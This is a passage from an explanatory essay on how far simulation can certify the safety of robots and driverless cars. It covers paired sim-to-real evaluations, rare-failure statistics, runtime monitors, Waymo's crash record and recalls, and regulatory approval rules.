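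Yang and colleagues compared simulated and real trials for 22 combinations of robot and task in the Genie Sim benchmark, with tasks such as sorting fruit, stacking blocks and folding towels. They matched each simulated layout to a real one and ran the same number of trials in both, between 30 and 100 where they report the number. People scored the real trials, and a program scored the simulated ones by the same criteria.

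On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated and real scores differed by 0.0405 on average, and their correlation was 0.9686. The simulated score was never more than 0.11 too low or 0.08 too high. Yang and colleagues also tested 14 of the combinations in the simulator before calibration. For these, calibration reduced the average difference from 0.055 to 0.044.

Some of the remaining difference is probably chance. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time, its success rates in two independent sets of 50 trials will differ by about 0.07 on average. Genie Sim's scores should vary less because they average over several stages of a task, but Yang and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals.

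The high correlation partly reflects the variety of tasks. Real scores ranged from 0.24 for stacking blocks to 1.00 for sorting fruit, so a simulator that reproduced only each task's difficulty would also have a high correlation. To predict failures, a simulator would have to show which attempts at the same task fail.

The scores are also a poor measure of catastrophes, because a robot that grasps a bottle, carries it and then drops it on someone's foot still gets credit for the stages it completed. In one task, packing goods in a supermarket, the score was 1.00 in simulation and 0.95 in reality.

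The policies had learned from real-robot data, as had those in Zhang and colleagues' tests with soft objects, so the result is weaker evidence about policies trained in the simulator.

World Labs, a company that builds AI models of three-dimensional scenes, makes broader claims about its own technology. In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), it says its simulations can train robots for complex manipulation without any real training data and predict which policies will succeed on hardware. It also says the robots then operate reliably for hours. But a simulation can predict which of two policies is better without giving an accurate failure rate for either. A few hours of operation also provide little evidence about rare failures, since ten hours without a failure are compatible with an average of one every 3.3 hours.

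### The corrected estimate

Let $Y$ be the outcome of a real trial, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $F$ the simulated outcome under the same conditions. The real success rate equals the simulated rate plus the average difference between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=\mathbb{E}[F]+\mathbb{E}[Y-F]$$

Engineers can estimate the first term from a large number $N$ of simulations and the second from a small number $n$ of pairs:

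$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)$$

If the robot succeeds in 95% of the simulations, but in the pairs it succeeds five percentage points less often in reality than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 90%. This estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, as long as the pairs and the extra simulations use conditions drawn from the same distribution.

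A good simulator makes the estimate more precise. If the extra simulations are independent of the pairs, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_F^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_F^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{n}$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ are the variances of real and simulated outcomes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes of a pair.

Suppose the true success rate is 90% in both simulation and reality, so each variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With 50 real trials alone, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/50}=0.042$. If the engineers pair those trials with simulations, run 5,000 more simulations and have a correlation of 0.8, it becomes

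$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{5000}+\frac{0.18\times(1-0.8)}{50}}=0.027$$

Getting the same precision without simulation would take about 122 real trials. More simulations would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining error comes from the 50 pairs. In this example, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. Below that, subtracting the simulated outcomes adds more noise than it removes.

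The usual standard error can be badly wrong when there are few pairs. Suppose the robot succeeds 94% of the time in simulation but only 90% in reality, because the simulator leaves out a failure that occurs in 4% of real trials. With 50 pairs, there is a 13% chance that none contains this failure. If that happens and the simulated and real results match in every pair, the correction is zero and the estimate is about four percentage points too high, although its calculated standard error is only 0.3 points.

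### How many hardware trials the correction saves

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using intervals that remain valid for small samples. Their method, SureSim, applies the corrected estimate to robot policies. They tested it on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A program generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, and the simulated robot handled that model from nearly the same starting position. They had more than 2,100 other digital objects for the extra simulations.

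The evaluation covered two policies. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model, fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box. Both received partial credit for grasping an object without completing the task. Each analysis used 60 pairs and a confidence level of 90%.

| Test | Average real score | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
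|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The variances alone suggest that, with unlimited simulations, the 60 pairs should be as informative as nearly twice as many real trials. The actual gain was smaller because an interval that is valid for small samples has to allow for large differences between simulated and real results that the pairs may have missed.

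To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and reality, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real start. Even a perfect simulator could not predict every outcome, because a real robot may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same position.

The extra objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the two sets only approximately met the requirement that they follow the same distribution. In the four-position test, the simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. The difference could be due to chance, or the extra objects may have been harder.

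### Why rare failures are different

The last row of the table is closest to safety testing, where the robot almost always succeeds. The simulator did not predict the few real failures, so the differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, and the correction had no benefit.

This problem gets worse as failures become rarer. Suppose the simulated and real robots each fail with a small probability $p$, and the outcomes of a pair disagree with probability $q$. The variance of the differences is then $q$, while the variance of the real outcomes is about $p$. The correction therefore improves precision only if $q<p$, so the simulator must mispredict runs less often than the real robot fails. If the robot fails once in a million runs, the simulator must be wrong in fewer than one run in a million.

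A small number of pairs cannot confirm this. If 50 pairs all agree, the upper limit on the rate of disagreement at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

or about 6%. A billion simulations without a failure would leave this limit unchanged, because the robot could still fail in runs where the simulator predicts success. By the $3/n$ rule, lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million pairs. Each pair includes a real trial, so this is as much hardware testing as engineers would need without a simulator.

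Engineers can concentrate the real trials on conditions that look dangerous in simulation. Suppose all simulated falls happen on ice, which occurs on one trip in 10,000. If the real robot then completes 300 trips on ice without falling, its risk of falling on an icy trip is at most about 1%, which adds at most one in a million to the overall risk. But these trials don't measure the risk on the other 99.99% of trips, where the simulator may have missed a hazard. Showing that the risk there is at most one in a million still takes about three million real trips without a fall, unless engineers can justify further assumptions.

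### Measuring simulator error at each step

One such assumption is that the simulator's error at each step stays within a measured limit. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured this limit for a quadruped and for a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech. They represented both robots with the same simple model, which predicts position and heading from the commanded speed and turning rate.

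They repeatedly drove the robot to a random place, gave it a random command and compared its motion with the model's prediction. They took the largest error among $N$ measurements as the limit. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all possible errors exceeded this limit, the chance that all $N$ measurements missed these larger errors would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For the wheeled robot, 600 measurements give a limit that covers at least 99.5% of errors with 95% confidence. For the quadruped, 100 measurements give a limit that covers at least 97% of errors with the same confidence.

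Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every simulated step. They looked for a controller that avoided obstacles in at least 99% of these simulated runs, again with 95% confidence. On hardware, the wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 further runs and the quadruped in all 10. These results are encouraging but still compatible with failure rates as high as 7% for the wheeled robot and 26% for the quadruped.

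The measured limit applies to single steps, while a run could last 200. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, 63% of 200-step runs will exceed it at least once. One large error does not necessarily cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer covers the run. To keep the chance of any such error below one in a million over 200 steps, engineers would need about 600 million failure-free measurements. Akella and colleagues held each command on the quadruped for one second, so collecting that many would take 19 years, not counting the time needed to move between positions.

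Random disturbances in simulation can also be too mild. If a robot drifts 1 cm to the left at every step, it is 1 m off course after 100 steps unless the controller corrects it. Independent random errors of up to 1 cm in either direction largely cancel out, and typically leave it about 6 cm off course. A controller that passes a test with random errors could therefore fail on a robot with a bent wheel, even if no single error exceeds 1 cm.

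The limit also covers only the kinds of environments and commands that the engineers sampled. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that the measured gap can differ between environments. A limit measured on a dry laboratory floor may therefore be too small for a wet floor.

### Component tests, restricted domains and monitors

Component tests can provide far more data than trials of the whole robot. A test rig that applies a brake once a second completes three million cycles in 35 days, enough to show a failure rate below one in a million if the brake never fails. The result applies only to the loads and temperatures tested, so engineers also need to know how often the robot will exceed them.

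Redundant components can reduce testing further. Suppose the robot hits someone only if both its camera and its bumper sensor fail to detect the person. If each fails once in 1,000 encounters, independently of the other, both fail together once in a million. About 3,000 failure-free tests of each sensor would support those rates at 95% confidence. But if a power fault disables both sensors once in 100,000 encounters, the combined failure rate is at least ten times as high. Testing the sensors separately would not reveal this, so the calculation depends on evidence that their failures are independent.

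Engineers can also restrict the *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which the robot is meant to work. A ban on icy surfaces removes the risk of falling on ice only if the robot stays off them. If it moves onto ice unnoticed on one trip in 10,000 and falls on 1% of those trips, ice still causes one fall per million trips.

Some restrictions limit the harm from a failure rather than its probability. A 50 kg robot has 100 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s but 1.6 joules at 0.25 m/s. The lower speed makes a collision less dangerous whatever policy mistake caused it, although the robot could still crush someone by falling on them.

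A *runtime monitor* looks for conditions unlike those in the tests and hands control to a fallback controller. If $u$ is the share of runs with unfamiliar conditions, $m$ the chance that the monitor misses them and $b$ the chance that the fallback fails, then

$$p\le p_{\text{familiar}}+u(m+b)$$

If unfamiliar conditions occur in one run out of 1,000 and each kind of error has a 1% chance, the second term is 20 in a million. To reduce it to one in a million, the two error rates must total at most 0.1%. Engineers can test the monitor on conditions they left out of its training, such as mud or thick smoke. They cannot test it on conditions that nobody has thought of, so its miss rate for those remains unknown.

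### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues propose combining these kinds of evidence under the name *provable probabilistic safety*. Developers would prove that the robot's real failure probability is below a stated threshold, not that it is zero, and would lower the threshold as the system improves. A good simulation result would not be enough, because the proof has to include limits on the errors in the simulated robot and its surroundings.

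The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the acceptable failure rate. He and colleagues cite one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Showing this directly takes about 30,000 failure-free items, or 83 hours at ten seconds each, so a developer can do it on hardware without relying on a simulator. For aircraft, they cite one failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show directly, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop.

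To reduce the work, He and colleagues propose formal verification for one region of scenarios and sampling for the rest. Their supplement shows that this reduces the error from the limited number of simulations but leaves the other two errors unchanged. They suggest estimating the error in the simulated robot from paired samples from simulation and reality. With only 50 pairs, however, the statistical upper limit on disagreement is nearly 60,000 times a threshold of one in a million.

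The verified region could still make hardware testing easier if the proof also holds for the real robot. If the proof covers 99% of scenarios, developers could run the 30,000 failure-free trials needed for the remaining 1% on hardware. Those trials would establish the one-in-a-million limit directly, and the simulator would mainly help engineers find situations worth testing.

This calculation depends on how often the robot leaves the verified region. If scenarios outside it make up 2% of real scenarios instead of 1%, the risk limit doubles. Engineers can measure this share quite easily, since 10,000 recorded trips would be enough to estimate a 1% share to within about 0.2 percentage points. Showing that the proof's assumptions hold is much harder, and the risk that they don't must fit within the one-in-a-million limit.

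He and colleagues say that developers must re-verify the system after every algorithm update, and they know of no effective solution in practical use. At one minute each, 30,000 real trials would take one robot about three weeks, or ten robots about two days. Faster sampling in simulation would not shorten these trials.

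## Approval rules and the record of deployed systems

Even 30,000 hardware trials would test only conditions that somebody chose. Records of machines in daily use also include floods, stopped school buses and children running into the road, in unplanned combinations that a laboratory would miss. However, these records rarely include a control group, and companies decide where their machines operate, how much to publish and whether to explain their training methods.

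### Simulation-trained robots outside the laboratory

One of the few controlled field experiments with a simulation-trained policy used balloons from Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet that provided internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons could only rise or sink, so they navigated by moving to a layer of air where the wind blew in a useful direction. In *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to keep a balloon near a fixed point. They simulated the winds from historical weather data and added random variation to represent forecast errors.

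In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, the new policy did better than Loon's previous controller. This is good evidence of ordinary performance, but we can learn little about catastrophes from it, because a balloon that drifts away can often return and has nothing nearby to hit. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021.

There is no comparable public experiment with commercial legged robots. In *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Boston Dynamics described how it added a simulation-trained policy to the walking software of Spot, its commercial quadruped. The policy adjusts the settings of a conventional controller instead of moving the joints directly. A low rate of falls at customers' sites would therefore be evidence for the combination of policy and controller, not for the policy alone. US car regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars, but no similar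 federal rule covers falls by legged robots.

One of the more detailed records for humanoids comes from Figure, whose robots loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. It said the hardware failed most often in the forearm, a kind of wear that training simulators usually leave out. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance of seeing one in 1,250 hours is only 12%.

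Other humanoid results are demonstrations. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026), Skild AI's policy played the equivalent of more than 140 years of simulated soccer against recent versions of itself. Skild AI reports that the policy can also play against people on a real robot. The company hasn't yet published the details of the transfer, and the announcement doesn't show that the robot performs better at commercial tasks.

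### What 271 million driverless miles show

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have a much longer record. Waymo, which Alphabet also owns, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This record does not test simulation-trained reinforcement learning alone, because Waymo also develops its driving software with recordings of real traffic, and its cars can request advice from remote staff.

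Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate counts calculated from Waymo's published figures. The 95% intervals include uncertainty in the number of Waymo crashes but not in the human crash rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
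| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but systematic errors in the comparison could be larger than the intervals. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The human rate also accounts for where Waymo drives but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

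Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence. The total also combines many software versions over several years, so a dangerous change in the latest version would hardly affect the average.

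Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The study gives some evidence about situations too rare for the road record, but it covers only crashes that humans had, so it can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only the software would cause.

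### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The reporting rules for driverless cars covered even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their sample had 736 crashes from several companies, and they kept only the 22% that met this test.

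This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its cars rarely ran into the back of another vehicle. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

The average doesn't show which categories have little data. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, and across all cities its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. These figures are based on only two Austin crashes and three cyclist crashes, so neither shows that Waymo was worse. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, which lowers the injury rate independently of driving skill.

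The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27 in police records. Correcting for unreported crashes raises their figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only about 64% below the corrected police figure.

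The results also don't extend to other companies. Cruise, a competitor, stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that were serious enough to report, but could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo published the necessary mileage. They recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and place.

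Researchers can still compare the types of crashes without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal crash reports. In Waymo's data, crashes with other vehicles at intersections make up 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but 8% of Waymo's own. The difference can show which crashes a system avoids best, but the percentages would be the same for a company with ten times as many crashes of every type.

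Quartz (2026) reports another criticism, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore evidence only about driving on such roads.

### Driving software trained only in simulation

GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple, comes closer to the training methods in earlier sections. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy without recordings of human drivers. Copies of the policy drove among one another and learned by trial and error over 1.6 billion simulated km, nearly four times the distance in Waymo's driverless record.

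The finished policy set records on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. Some of the tests used recorded traffic and showed that the policy could handle human behaviour it had never seen. These results show that self-play can teach traffic behaviour, but the researchers did not run the policy on a real car. The tests also left out many of the sensing errors a real car would have, because the policy received the positions of other road users directly instead of having to find them in camera images.

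### How Waymo's cars came to pass stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some cars running Waymo's software stopped but drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in the arm. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

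Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new software version changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before. Testing the feature and the prediction method separately could therefore have missed the problem.

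Waymo deployed the new version widely in mid-September 2025. The first known violation happened on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in violations. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

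The violations continued after the recall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 in total by late January. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. A simulation of the driving software alone would not have included the human assistant's mistake.

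On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

Waymo has also argued that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company as saying its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and that human drivers in Austin once committed more than 10,000 violations a year. These numbers are not enough to test the claim, because a comparison needs the number of encounters for both groups in the same city.

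The citations give a rough idea of how hard the fault was to find. If Waymo's cars met 2,000 school buses a week, the 12 citations over about seven weeks would amount to about one per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test of 100 randomly chosen encounters would have a 92% chance of missing the fault. The true rate was probably higher, since police do not see every violation.

### A flooded road and a child near a school

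A second recall, in May 2026, concerned flooded roads. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for deep water but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no final software fix when it announced the recall. To reduce the risk in the meantime, it narrowed the cars' operating domain through tighter weather restrictions and updated maps (NHTSA, 2026).

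In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In Waymo's simulation, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The comparison assumes the human would also have approached at 17 mph. It measures the car's reaction once the child appeared, not whether it should have been driving more slowly near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation that includes the car's intended behaviour in school zones. A simulator can reproduce braking accurately and still leave out the earlier choice of speed that made hard braking necessary.

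### What approval rules accept as simulated evidence

Regulators often have to decide before a long field record exists. According to Popov and colleagues, matching the average driver in Germany would require an accident rate below one per 100,000 hours, which is too low to confirm by test driving alone before large-scale deployment.

US federal law does not require approval before a driverless car goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Some states, including California, require permits. In the school bus case, for example, Waymo chose what evidence was sufficient to release its software, and the federal investigation began after violations had occurred.

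European rules require approval first. Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, accepts simulated tests if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. The UN's guidelines for assessing automated driving use the same approach. The *credibility assessment* examines five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
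- **Accuracy:** how closely its results match measured data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the vehicle and its operating domain.

Manufacturers have to support the accuracy claim by comparing simulated results with physical tests, as in the paired evaluations in the previous section. The UN guidelines also combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch. This protects against reliance on a single method, but a credible simulator does not establish how often the car will fail. A simulator could match every braking test on the track and still lack scenarios in which the car's software wrongly classifies the car as blocking a bus.

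ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no component has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but mistakes a reflection for an obstacle. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to find unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk from known ones, and they can use simulation for both. However, a list of known scenarios doesn't show how many unknown ones remain.

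UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The first edition appeared in 2020 and the third in 2023. A developer who uses simulation must explain why the results apply to the real product and check the argument against data from operation. The standard sets no pass mark or fixed number of simulated miles. This flexibility suits new technology, but the result depends heavily on whether the reviewers notice a missing hazard.

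Independent tests can make such reviews rely less on the developer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It demonstrated only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations the researchers had not known about. The tests were clearly sensitive enough to reject this system, but a much better one could pass them all and still have a rare fault.

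Approval testing also relies on the assumption that success in one scenario predicts success in similar ones. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car can complete a manoeuvre from one position, so testers expect it to succeed when started partway through. Most of the eight autopilots in the study did not behave this consistently. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees, and recommend that developers design autopilots to be consistent from the start.

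A test can also be too easy to reveal anything, so a useful scenario has to force the car to change its behaviour. For example, if the car approaches a green light and can cross safely without slowing down, a careful system and one that ignores traffic lights will both pass.

### Approving systems that learn in operation

If a policy keeps learning after approval, the version in use may no longer be the one that was approved. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) avoided this problem in its 2024 guidance on machine learning by covering only models that stop learning before approval. The guidance also excludes reinforcement learning, so a flight policy trained that way in simulation would fall outside it even if its weights were fixed.

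UN Regulation 156 requires car manufacturers to control and record software updates and to check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. These rules suit frozen releases, in which engineers test each version before installing it. In the US, Waymo began installing its school bus fix six days after deciding to release it. A quick release can remove a known danger early, but it leaves less time to find new faults.

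The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers factory robots and other machines, applies from January 2027. It requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. A robot that learns a better way to pick up boxes may not need this assessment if a separate, fixed system stops it when a person comes near, but it does need one if it also learns when to stop.

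The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance. The manufacturer has to describe each planned change, how it will test the change and what risks the change could create. It can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application. Such a plan could work for a surgical robot that gets an update twice a year. It would be much harder to write one for a system like Pan and colleagues' drone, which replaces its policy every five seconds.
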